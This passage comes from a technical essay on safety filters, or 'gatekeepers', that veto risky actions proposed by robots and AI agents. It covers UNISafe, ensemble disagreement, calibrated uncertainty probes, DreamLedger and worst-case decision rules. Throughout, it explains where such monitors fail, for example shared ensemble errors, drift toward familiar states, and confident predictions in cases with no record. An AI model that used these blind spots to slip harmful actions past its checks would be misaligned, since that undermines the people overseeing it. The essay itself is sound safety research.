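A margin for the present state isn't enough, because a block can still be standing when nothing can stop it from falling. UNISafe therefore learns a safety value function V that looks ahead:

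V(z) = min { m(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach },

where z′ is the next state. V is the lowest margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a car has a margin of 0.8 and is approaching a wall. The lowest margin on the way is 0.3 if it turns left, −0.2 if it turns right and −0.5 if it goes straight on. V is then 0.3. A little later all three numbers may be negative, and V is negative too, although the car hasn't touched the wall yet.

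The same calculation produces a fallback policy, which always takes the action with the highest V, here the left turn. At run time, UNISafe predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If V for that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

UNISafe learns V and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so model exploitation can corrupt the safety filter. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a Dubins car, a mathematical model of a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The car has to avoid two regions, but the training data contain no trajectories that enter one of them. When a sequence of actions takes the car into that region, the world model predicts that the car will teleport to somewhere safe. A value function learned from such predictions rates the path as safe.

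A gatekeeper can't detect the error from the predicted state alone, because the jump puts the car in a familiar place. The transition itself is unfamiliar, so UNISafe measures uncertainty for each state-action pair.

UNISafe's ensemble has ten small networks for the car and five for the robot arm. Each predicts a mean and a variance for the next latent state. The networks are separate from the world model because ensembling the world model proved difficult. A world model learns its latent states and its predictions together, so the ensemble members would be learning to predict a target that keeps changing. A small separate ensemble also needs less computation. UNISafe produces a prediction and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds on a standard desktop computer. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the separate networks may not faithfully reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

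To measure disagreement, UNISafe uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence. This is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, so it resembles mutual information. It replaces the usual entropy with a variant, Rényi entropy, that has an exact formula for averages of normal distributions. For two members with means a distance d apart and the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to

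u = −ln [ (1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²)) / 2 ].

The value of u is zero when the means coincide and approaches ln 2, about 0.69, as they move apart. Suppose two members predict 200 and 220 deletions. If both give a standard deviation of 10, u is 0.38. If both give a standard deviation of 100, u is only 0.005, because a gap of 20 is small relative to that much noise. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a gatekeeper that used only that variance would treat them alike.

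UNISafe then enlarges the set of failures to include every transition whose uncertainty u exceeds a threshold ε. It replaces the margin m(z) with

min { m(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a recognised failure or the transition that led to it is too uncertain. Because V looks ahead, the filter can intervene before the robot reaches a point where every available action has uncertain consequences.

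The fallback action may also be too uncertain, for example when the scene looks nothing like the training data. Seo and colleagues add a rule that the robot must then stop and call for human help. In a demonstration, the robot kept working when a block had a different colour, but stopped when the scene changed drastically.

### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, applied to whole trajectories that resemble the training data. For the simulated robot arm, Seo and colleagues used 100 held-out trajectories. For each one, they found the uncertainty level that 95% of its transitions stayed below. They sorted these 100 levels and took the 96th smallest as the threshold. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its transitions stay within the threshold.

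This guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags familiar transitions, but not how often it misses hazards, because the held-out trajectories contain no unfamiliar transitions. An ensemble whose members always agreed would satisfy the guarantee without ever flagging anything, since its uncertainty and its threshold would both be zero.

Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only this component and that UNISafe as a whole may still fail. The world model can also mispredict a transition within the threshold, since world models make mistakes even in familiar situations. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how many hazards the filter catches.

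### Tests on a simulated car

The Dubins car is a useful test because its equations are known, so Seo and colleagues could calculate which states were truly safe. In one experiment, they trained the world model on 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the forbidden region. The filter had to infer from uncertainty alone that this region was dangerous.

| Uncertainty measure | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Balanced accuracy |
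|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% | 0.94 |
| Jensen-Rényi, threshold raised by 0.3 | 56% | 1% | 0.71 |
| Jensen-Rényi, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 3% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Variance of the members' means | 3% | 11% | 0.93 |
| Rarity of the predicted state alone | 44% | 1% | 0.77 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe ones. The calibrated threshold did best. Raising it made the filter rate more than half of the unsafe states as safe. Lowering it by the same amount roughly doubled the share of safe states rated as unsafe, but slightly reduced the more dangerous error of rating unsafe states as safe. An engineer who doubts the calibration and cares most about false approvals would do better to set the threshold too low than too high.

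The measure based only on the predicted state missed 44% of the unsafe states, as expected from the jumping car. The variance of the members' means, which Seo and colleagues call total uncertainty, did almost as well as the Jensen-Rényi divergence. They think the difference is small because the car's movements involve little randomness. When the car drove under each filter's fallback policy, 96.7% of the trajectories stayed safe with the Jensen-Rényi version and 93.8% with total uncertainty.

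In another experiment, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The data contained 1,000 trajectories from an expert who kept clear of danger and 50 random ones, a few of which hit the obstacle. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an earlier filter of the same design that ignores uncertainty. LatentSafe classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From about 10,000 safe starting positions, LatentSafe kept the car safe 98% of the time and UNISafe 97%. But from 181 difficult starts with the car pointing at the obstacle, LatentSafe kept it safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%.

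Uncertainty helped UNISafe most when the data contained few failures, which is the usual situation for serious harms. With no random trajectories, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500, both reached 0.97.

### Tests with a robot arm

The harder test was a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The proposer was a policy trained for the task. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starting conditions with each filter:

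| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| LatentSafe, which ignores uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

The standard version of UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate. The variant with total uncertainty had the lowest failure rate, at 18% of runs, although Seo and colleagues attribute the lowest rate to UNISafe. This variant overrode the policy so often that it left 28% of runs unfinished. The two versions' failure rates differ by two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 runs each.

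If the gap is real, the choice between the two versions depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unfinished run. The variant avoids 20 failures per 1,000 runs but leaves 200 more runs unfinished, so it is better only if a failure is more than ten times as bad. A limit of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1, at which the variant would be slightly better. For a toy stack of blocks, the standard version is clearly better, but a gatekeeper that guards live backups might need the variant.

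Frequent intervention doesn't by itself make a filter safe. Seo and colleagues also trained a filter with COMBO, a method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. The filter overrode 55% of steps, but the failure rate was still 41%, the same as with no filter.

A filter that ignores uncertainty can even make failures more frequent. When the proposer was instead a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, 44% of runs failed with no filter, 51% with LatentSafe and 15% with UNISafe. UNISafe's lower failure rate again came with unfinished runs, 28% of the total. When Seo and colleagues varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, UNISafe's failure rate with this proposer rose to 31%, compared with 58% with no filter.

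They also compared filtering with a MOPO-style penalty. A policy trained offline with such a penalty failed in 63% of ordinary runs and 95% of runs with the varied blocks. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. The comparison suggests that a filter catches dangers that remain after training with a penalty. They reported only one penalty strength, though, and a stronger penalty might have produced a more cautious policy.

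The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. A robot arm learned from 720 recorded attempts, of which 90 were failures. Seo and colleagues then took 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower and replayed them through each filter. To make the comparison fair, they gave LatentSafe a stricter limit on V. Even so, the tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe, compared with 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the steps and LatentSafe 8%.

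This is the most striking result of the study, but every replayed sequence was already known to end badly, so the replays measure the rate of false approvals but not of false refusals. The only evidence on false refusals is a demonstration in which a person using the remote control could still tilt and extract blocks freely. The towers also had nearly the same arrangement throughout, and Seo and colleagues say the model cannot reliably filter actions on a tower arranged entirely differently.

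### Disagreement as a training signal

An exploring agent uses disagreement in the opposite way, seeking out states where models disagree because it can learn most there. Liu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) use the same measure of disagreement for both purposes. They call the region where a world model's predictions are reliable its knowledge boundary, and estimate it from the variance among several small networks' predictions. The agent earns a bonus for visiting states where the variance is high, but when it practises inside the world model, a filter discards simulated trajectories that stay highly uncertain for too many steps.

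The filter flags a step if its uncertainty is more than a set number of standard deviations above the recent average for that step. This allows for the normal growth of uncertainty along a simulated trajectory. However, if all the simulated trajectories become unreliable together, the average rises too and the filter flags few steps. That may be acceptable in training, but a gatekeeper needs a threshold that stays fixed when all its inputs are unfamiliar.

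In a simulated highway-driving task, discarding uncertain simulations raised the average reward from 375 for the standard agent, DreamerV3, to 476, and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. It did not make crashes less severe, as their measured intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064. If that measure adds up over a whole drive, the longer distance accounts for the increase, since crash intensity was a little over 6 per metre for both agents.

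*ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow from a state, rather than an ensemble of networks that predict the next state. It adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their mean. Where this score is high, it relies less on simulated rewards further ahead and more on the critics' average estimate.

The score is optimistic, because disagreement raises it. It also mixes value with uncertainty, so a state that all critics rate highly can get the same score as one they disagree about. A gatekeeper would need to separate the two and count disagreement against the action.

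ELVIS shows that accounting for uncertainty can improve ordinary performance. It ranked first or second among three methods on all 14 simulated control tasks, and its average score dropped considerably when Du and colleagues removed the uncertainty mechanism. They also tested ELVIS on a real robot that sprays sand through clouds of dust. Over five trials, the robot wasted sand equal to 6% of the volume the job required, compared with 25% and 47% under two methods without uncertainty estimates. Those methods also differ from ELVIS in other ways, and none of these experiments measured safety.

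### Uncertainty without an ensemble

The largest world models generate video, and many have billions of parameters, so training and running five of them would be too expensive for most purposes. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a smaller network, a probe, to a single video model. The video model predicts what a robot's camera will show if the robot takes a given series of actions. For each small part of each frame, the probe estimates the probability that the generated picture is within a chosen distance of what the camera would really show.

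Mei and colleagues train the probe on recordings where the real outcome is known, using proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. The probe produces a heatmap laid over the video. In one example, the model generated a green object that appeared from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the heatmap marked it as unreliable. A gatekeeper could use such a map to refuse an action when the model is uncertain about an object that is about to fall, while ignoring uncertainty about irrelevant details such as the wallpaper.

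On test recordings from the same dataset, the probe's calibration errors were low, but its confidence correlated with the actual error at only −0.37 for the version with one fixed accuracy threshold and −0.17 for the version that works with any threshold. Like the base-rate forecaster, a probe can be well calibrated and still be poor at identifying bad predictions.

The probe's probabilities also combine chance and ignorance. It should report low confidence both for a coin toss, even with a thousand tosses in its training data, and for an object that never appeared there. Because it learned only from errors on its training data, its confidence in a new kind of scene is an extrapolation. Mei and colleagues tested this on 50 real robot trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. They report that the heatmaps still located the unreliable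 areas, but acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

Wen and colleagues also avoid an ensemble. Their system, LucidWM, reads each prediction as an amount of evidence S and calculates its doubt as

doubt = W / (W + S),

where W is a constant, set to 2 in their example. With S = 198, the doubt is 0.01. With S = 2, it is 0.5. Training removes evidence wherever experience doesn't support it, so a combination of state and action that the agent has never tried should end up with high doubt.

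LucidWM also accumulates doubt along a simulated trajectory by multiplying together the trust in each step, which is roughly one minus the doubt. After fifteen steps with a doubt of 0.05 each, trust falls to 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. If doubt were measured separately at each step, it would stay at 0.05 throughout.

In one experiment, Wen and colleagues repainted some of a maze's walls or opened a sealed room, and the agent then had to find its way through. A simple veto made the agent turn around whenever its uncertainty stayed high for three frames. In a pair of runs with the same weights and random seed, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps with the veto and 362 without it. Across the altered mazes, 143 of 145 vetoes occurred inside a changed room, so few were false alarms. However, this count leaves out any changed places that the agent passed through without a veto.

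## When the models agree and are wrong

A gatekeeper can use disagreement between the models in an ensemble to detect only errors that the models do not all share. Suppose five networks learn from the same server logs what a cleanup command does, and the logs contain no evidence that a nightly job copies deletions to the backup. All five wrongly predict that the backup will survive, and because they agree closely, the gatekeeper gets no warning.

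### How much of the error shows up as disagreement

Each member's error has a part that all members share and a part of its own. Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels the shared part, so disagreement reflects only the individual parts. If every member's error has variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation r, then

expected disagreement = s²(1 − r),

where disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions (with the usual division by one less than the number of members). At r = 0.8, disagreement shows only a fifth of the error variance.

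A gatekeeper usually relies on the average of the M members. If the errors average zero, the expected squared error of that average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/M).

For five members, in units of s²:

| Correlation r | Expected disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

As the correlation rises, the average prediction gets less accurate and the members disagree less, which weakens the warning. If a typical member misjudges the number of deleted files by 100 and r is 0.8, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 45 files, while their average is typically wrong by about 92. Increasing the ensemble to a hundred members only reduces the average's squared error from 0.84 to 0.80 of a single member's.

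An engineer who knew r could correct for it. With five members and r = 0.8, the correction would be to multiply their disagreement by 4.2. But the predictions alone are not enough to determine r. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about ensembles of models that score responses. When the members share an error, disagreement can be low while risk is high, and identifying the error takes an external reference or further assumptions. Even an estimate of r from past outcomes may be too low for an unfamiliar situation, where the members are more likely to be missing the same fact.

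### Why members make the same mistakes

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that disagreement in a deep ensemble captures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. This appeared to be the larger part in the paper's experiments, which helps explain why ensembles often work. But because all the members learn from the same logs, their disagreement does not show how the predictions would have changed with different logs.

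Missing labels have a similar effect. If the logs lack the outcomes of requests that human reviewers refused, all five members will underestimate the risk of unfiltered requests in the same way.

A common architecture can also give every member the same bias. If each network smooths over a sudden jump in the data, all five will be wrong near the jump in the same way. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, shows on artificial data that the networks' variance outputs can absorb this shared bias, so that the ensemble overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A gatekeeper using such an ensemble would mistake its own ignorance for randomness and have no reason to investigate.

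*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured the shortfall in a world model of a four-legged robot. The model's five members share a network that holds 89% of each member's parameters. For predictions one step ahead, the squared error was 174 times what the members' spread implied. In Singh's retrained versions, the ratio was 7.6 with a shared network and 2.6 with five separate networks. Under the formulas above, these ratios correspond to correlations of about 0.99, 0.88 and 0.71, counting chance in the outcome as shared error because no member can predict it. The figures for the retrained versions rest on only four independent stretches of data, and the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters.

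The spread of the published model still ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, so a gatekeeper might keep the ranking and correct the scale. However, the correction factor Singh needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. Fitting a separate factor for each prediction length brought the right share of errors within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. A gatekeeper most needs to anticipate the large errors that remain. The tests covered one robot, one gait and one dataset.

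Shared bias may matter less when the task is to compare two options. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied ensembles of language models that simulate people's answers to questions. Disagreement predicted errors in comparisons with an AUC of 0.87, which was 0.16 higher than for absolute levels. (The AUC is the probability that the models disagree more on a randomly chosen error than on a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Using only one model from each pretraining family left the AUC for comparisons almost unchanged, at 0.88. Disagreement probably works better for comparisons because a bias that affects both options cancels out. A gatekeeper with a fixed limit doesn't get this benefit, because it depends on the absolute level of risk.

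### Predictions that drift towards familiar states

In the cases so far, the ensemble's predictions were for the situation that the gatekeeper had to check. When a world model predicts many steps ahead, its errors can also move the prediction into a different situation, where the ensemble's members agree.

Berger and colleagues studied this in the recurrent world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. They trained the model on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five random seeds per task. They measured uncertainty by how much an ensemble of five networks disagreed about the next latent state. The world model then predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, without receiving any new images. To find the true error, Berger and colleagues replayed the actions from these predictions in the simulator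 and compared the predicted body positions with the real ones.

From familiar starts, the error grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first, correctly indicating that the start was unusual, but it soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, although the error kept growing. It fell because after a few steps the imagined robot was back in a familiar state, where the ensemble members' predictions agreed, while the real robot was in a different state.

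A gatekeeper that averages disagreement over the whole prediction, or checks only the end, could miss an early rise in disagreement. Using the highest value along the way would preserve that warning, but it would not help with familiar starts, where disagreement never rises. UNISafe, which relies on latent disagreement, checks every transition separately, so it should catch an unusual first step. It could still miss an error that accumulates over familiar steps.

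Across 1,000 random starts per seed, the model also systematically predicted more reward for imagined sequences than the same actions earned in the simulator. When the model received a new image before each prediction, its reward estimates were accurate. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states that predictions drift toward are often high-reward ones, because a trained agent spends much of its time doing well.

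The evidence for these findings varies in strength. Berger and colleagues measured the growing error and the excess reward, which they report as curves without a numerical table. Their claim that familiar regions attract the predictions rests on two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task. They call this analysis qualitative and ask readers not to treat it as definitive. They are also cautious about linking this attraction to the excess reward, and they did not test a safety filter.

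Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar weakness in another kind of image-based model. Disagreement among five separately trained predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual error when the actions resembled those of a trained policy, but 0.03 when the actions were random. Predictions moved towards the training data here too, but the results did not meet the criterion Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor.

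One remedy is to add a measure of distance from the training data to the disagreement score. When Vakalis tried this, the combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the family of models used to design it, but slightly worse in two other families, where it was applied unchanged. Disagreement alone remained informative in those two families, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Engineers therefore have to test such a remedy on their own world model.

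### Unpredictable is not the same as dangerous

Even a model that can identify exactly which of its predictions are unreliable may fail to identify dangerous actions. If a command deletes the production database, all five models in the ensemble may correctly predict that every record will disappear, so they agree completely even though the harm is certain. An unpredictable result can also be harmless, as when a script creates a file with a random name.

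In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested a planner that used disagreement as its measure of danger. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed its surroundings by lidar, which measures distances with light, and could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. At each step, the planner compared 50 possible action sequences and chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted distance to the goal and a weighted penalty for risk.

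Wang compared four penalties over 200 episodes each. They were based on the world model's disagreement, the shortest predicted lidar distance, the predicted time until an obstacle came too close, and collision predictions from a small network trained on past collisions. Without any penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision.

| Penalty | Collisions at weight 1 | Collisions at weight 5 | AUC for collisions |
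|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Trained collision predictor | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 12% | 11% | Not given |
| Lidar distance | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Wang argues that obstacles become predictable once the robot has observed them, so the models can disagree little right beside them. Disagreement was higher in open areas with little training data, so penalising it would push the robot out of open space and into narrow passages. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06.

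The rise from 26% to 34% is weaker evidence than the rest of the table. It is a difference of 16 collisions in 200 episodes, and Wang reports no significance test for it. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The AUC of 0.60 and near-zero correlation suggest that disagreement is a poor predictor of collisions in either direction, rather than anti-correlated with safety as Wang describes it.

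The lidar penalty's success is unsurprising, because lidar distance nearly defines a collision. The planner's cost function otherwise had no term for obstacles, so any penalty based on them was likely to help. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement is a poor substitute for predicting harm. It doesn't test using the two together, as UNISafe does.

This is a single-author workshop paper, and some of its details are inconsistent. Wang describes the fall from 26% to 14% as an order of magnitude, but it is a drop of nearly half. The 26% baseline matches none of the four world models in the paper's own comparison, whose collision rates run from 12% to 38%. The collision predictor's stated inputs are the robot's position, velocity and action. They don't include the obstacles, which are in new places every episode, so an AUC of 0.97 is hard to explain. Wang also limits the claim to partially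 observable settings with sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly elsewhere. A server agent faces both conditions, since it can't see every link to a backup and one character in a path can decide whether a file survives.

The distinction between unpredictable and dangerous doesn't depend on these figures, and it separates two failures that look similar. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues, the ensemble members agreed on wrong predictions, which a better ensemble might help with. Near Wang's obstacles, the members could agree on correct predictions, but the planner treated their agreement as a sign of safety. That failure calls for an explicit prediction of harm.

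### What a harm predictor has not seen

A predictor trained on outcomes can make that prediction, but only for the kinds of harm in its labels. Wang's predictor learned from about 50,000 labelled steps in an arena where a collision was the only harm. If none of the deletions in a gatekeeper's labelled data reached a live backup, its harm predictor could assign a 1% risk to the first deletion that does. Its output would not show that the data contained no similar case.

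Training five harm predictors on the same labels may not reveal the missing case, since none of them was trained on it. Disagreement among the members of the world model ensemble might reveal it. If they differ over whether the command follows a link out of the folder, the gatekeeper has a reason to check the link, regardless of the harm predictor's output.

Wang proposes checking any risk signal against labelled outcomes before using it, and rejecting signals with an AUC below 0.65. This is a sensible test of whether a signal can predict recorded harms, and disagreement failed it. But disagreement is mainly useful for flagging cases that the records do not cover, and this test includes none of those. A fairer test would leave one kind of harm out of all the training data and measure how often each signal flags it.

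The harm predictor estimates how often similar actions have caused harm, and disagreement gives some indication of whether there have been any. A gatekeeper can refuse an action when either the harm score or the disagreement is too high. In the cleanup example, it would then refuse the command despite a harm score of 0.01 if the members disagreed too much about which files would be deleted. This rule still fails when the members wrongly agree that a command is harmless and the labels contain no similar case.

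### Trust based on past predictions

Another way to find shared errors is to record how earlier predictions turned out. If a world model has repeatedly been wrong about deletions on one kind of server, the record shows it even when every member of the ensemble is confident.

*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian et al., 2026) keeps such a record for robots. When the planner relies on a prediction, the system stores it as a claim with a test fixed in advance, such as whether a pushed object stops within 4 cm of a certain point. Once the robot can observe the result, the system marks the claim as met or failed. It discards results that a sensor error could have caused.

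The record groups claims by operating condition, region and how far ahead they predict. Before relying on a new prediction, DreamLedger estimates its probability of coming true from the success rate of similar claims and the model's current confidence signals. If a group has fewer than 25 results, it uses a broader group. When the estimate is below a threshold, the planner does not use the prediction and either shortens its plan or makes another observation.

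To test whether the history improved the choice of refusals, Li and colleagues compared versions that refused equally often in a simulated two-dimensional navigation task. Removing the history raised the failure rate of the predictions the planner relied on by 2.2 percentage points, and erasing it after every episode raised the rate by 2.7 points. But these two versions also reached the goal more often than the one that kept the full history, by 8 and 7 points respectively.

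They also carried out a random share of the refused plans to obtain the missing outcomes. At one threshold, 31% of the refused predictions failed, compared with 21% of the accepted ones. After they added obstacles to one part of each map, the rates were 72% and 20%. Refused predictions failed more often in both cases, but in the ordinary maps about two thirds of them would have come true.

DreamLedger did not always separate reliable from unreliable predictions better than an ensemble. In simulated drone flights with little history, it did worse than a five-member ensemble in the original runs and about as well in a repeat.

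On a real robot arm that pushed objects, DreamLedger completed 18 of 21 tasks. A planner that accepted every prediction completed 20, and one that refused at random for two difficult types of object completed 21. DreamLedger fell short partly because its fallback, a probing movement, could stop before the arm touched a slippery object. After this was fixed, DreamLedger completed all 11 remaining tasks. These samples are too small to rank the three planners, and they give no evidence that the record improved task success on the real robot.

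One hardware episode shows how slowly a success rate can respond to change after a good record. Predictions for cylinders came true 53 times out of 53, then began to fail. DreamLedger accepted twelve failures in a row before the success rate fell to 53/65, or 0.8154, just below the threshold of 0.816. With 530 earlier successes, it would have taken 120 failures. If DreamLedger had counted only the last 20 results, it would have refused after four failures, but short records fluctuate more by chance. Twelve misplaced cylinders do little damage, but for a gatekeeper that protects backups, even one failure might be too many.

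DreamLedger's claims also concern accuracy rather than harm. A command that deletes exactly the 4,000 files it was predicted to delete improves the record, even if those files were the only copies. To learn about harm, the system would need claims such as "every deleted file still has a copy elsewhere", and somebody would have to check whether they were true.

When there is no comparable record, the simulated versions use a neutral success rate of 0.5 and combine it with the model's other signals. A confident model's prediction can therefore still be accepted the first time a new kind of case comes up. That may be reasonable for a robot that can look again and correct its course, but for an action that nobody can undo, the gatekeeper would have to treat the missing record as a reason to refuse.

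## Conservative rules for refusing

An improbable but dangerous hypothesis, disagreement within an ensemble and a missing record are all reasons for caution, but a gatekeeper needs a rule for deciding whether they justify refusing an action. A conservative rule treats uncertainty about harm as a reason to refuse. Different conservative rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same action, even when the probabilities are the same.

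### Verdicts on the cleanup command

The gatekeeper in the cleanup example has three hypotheses. Under A, the folder holds only temporary files (posterior 0.90, risk 0.001). Under B, the folder links to a live backup (posterior 0.08, risk 0.30). Under C, the path variable is unset (posterior 0.02, risk 0.95). The limit is 0.05.

| Rule | Risk compared with the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 0.001 | Approve |
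| Posterior average | 0.0439 | Approve |
| 90% quantile | 0.001 | Approve |
| 95% quantile | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Average over the worst 10% | 0.43 | Refuse |
| Worst case over A and B | 0.30 | Refuse |
| Worst case over A, B and C | 0.95 | Refuse |

The posterior average is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0439. It includes every hypothesis, but it doesn't distinguish the command from a routine action with a well-established risk of 4.39%.

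To compute a quantile, the gatekeeper sorts the hypotheses by risk and adds up their posteriors, starting with the safest, until the total reaches the chosen level. A alone reaches 90%, and A and B together reach 98%, so the 95% quantile is B's risk. Raising the level from 90% to 95% multiplies the result by 300. Hypotheses beyond the chosen level also have no effect on the result. At the 95% level, the most dangerous hypothesis has no influence if its posterior is 0.04, even if it makes harm certain.

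A tail average covers the whole dangerous end of the posterior. The worst 10% consists of B and C, so its average is (0.08 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.95) / 0.10 = 0.43. Over the worst 5%, the average is 0.56. Over the full 100%, it equals the posterior average, and as the tail shrinks it approaches the worst case. The cleanup command fails this test for any tail smaller than about 88%, so only a gatekeeper with very little caution would approve it.

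Conservative rules are stricter when an action's risk is unknown, but not when the risk is known and only the outcome is uncertain. The restart (action X) has a known risk of 5%, so every rule in the table gives 0.05 and approves it. The new script (action Y) has a risk of either 0 or 10%, with even odds. The posterior average is still 0.05, so that rule approves the script too, but the 95% quantile, the tail average and the worst case all give 0.10 and refuse it.

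### Benefit, loss and the limit

The limit of 0.05 suits someone who considers harm 19 times as bad as losing a good action, but that ratio varies between actions. Suppose the cleanup frees disk space worth £50, and the harm would cost £20,000. If p is the probability of harm, approving gains (1 − p) × 50 − p × 20,000 on average, which is positive only if p is below 50/20,050, or about 0.0025. The posterior average of 0.0439 is far above that, so the gatekeeper refuses even without a conservative rule. If engineers could repair the harm for £500, the limit would be 50/550, or about 0.09, and the gatekeeper would approve the cleanup at the same posterior average.

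The loss can also differ between hypotheses. An unset path variable might destroy ten times as much as a link to the backup. Taking one good cleanup as the unit, suppose harm costs 19 under A and B and 190 under C. The expected loss is then

0.0009 × 19 + 0.024 × 19 + 0.019 × 190 ≈ 4.1,

against an expected benefit of 0.96, so the gatekeeper should refuse. If harm costs 19 under every hypothesis, the expected loss is only 0.83 and the average favours approval. A single yes-or-no harm event hides this difference. Engineers can define several harm events instead, with a stricter limit for the more serious ones.

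A worst-case rule can use the same limit, R/(R + L), where R is the benefit of a good action and L is the loss from harm. The value of approving falls as the risk rises, so approving is better than refusing in the worst case exactly when the highest risk in the set is below the limit. If R = 1, L = 19 and refusing is worth zero, approving the cleanup is worth 0.98 under A, −5 under B and −18 under C.

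This shortcut works only if refusing is harmless. If the server will crash when its disk fills up, refusing also has a worst case, perhaps under a different hypothesis, and the gatekeeper has to compare the two worst cases.

### The argument for the worst case

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald considered minimax solutions, which minimize the largest expected loss, reasonable in general when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes his remark and gives the rule a foundation. Because Wald's defence depends on lacking a known prior, a gatekeeper with well-supported posteriors for A, B and C has less reason to ignore them.

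Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, start from conditions on a person's preferences. Some are standard, such as that she can rank all options consistently. Two conditions distinguish their theory:

- Mixing two options with the same *certain* outcome must not reverse her preference between them. Standard expected utility theory demands this for mixtures with any third option.
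- If she is indifferent between two options, she must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The second condition, uncertainty aversion, makes hedging attractive. Suppose someone has no preference between betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn. If she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning goes from unknown to exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains.

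Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies all their conditions if and only if she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The set is convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. For the cleanup command, adding mixtures of A and B leaves the worst-case risk at 0.30, because the risk under any mixture lies between 0.001 and 0.30.

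The theorem shows that worst-case reasoning can be a coherent policy, but it doesn't identify the right set or prove that everyone should accept uncertainty aversion. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, points out that people don't always dislike ambiguity. If the urns have ten possible colours instead of two, they tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn.

A gatekeeper that places the burden of proof on the proposer can also arrive at the worst-case rule, even without a taste for hedging. The argument starts from the unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. Few people dispute this rule's recommendations, according to Hill, but it often makes none. With A and B in the set, it makes none about the cleanup command, because A favours approving and B favours refusing. Hill mentions falling back on the status quo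 in such cases. If the status quo is that the command does not run, the gatekeeper approves only when every hypothesis in the set favours approval, which is the worst-case rule again.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), Gilboa, Schmeidler and two co-authors formally link the two rules. They call a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across those priors is at least as high as the alternative's.

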